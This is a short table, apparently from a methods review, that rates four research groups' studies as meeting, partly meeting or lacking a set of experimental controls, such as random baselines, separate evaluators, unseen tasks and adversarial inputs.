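| Control | Hegazy and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Poupart and colleagues |
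|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed constant | partly met | partly met | absent | met |
| Constant trained on the same signal | absent | absent | absent | met |
| Hand-designed rule or probe threshold | partly met | met | partly met | partly met |
| Random direction or choice | absent | met | absent | met |
| Random timing or replayed actions | absent | absent | absent | – |
| Equal side effects | partly met | absent | partly met | met |
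| Format correction | – | partly met | met | – |
| Prompt or adapter | absent | partly met | partly met | met |
| Evaluator separate from the training signal | partly met | absent | partly met | – |
| Unseen tasks | partly met | partly met | met | partly met |
| Inputs designed to fool the controller | partly met | absent | absent | – |
| Written answers | met | partly met | met | – |
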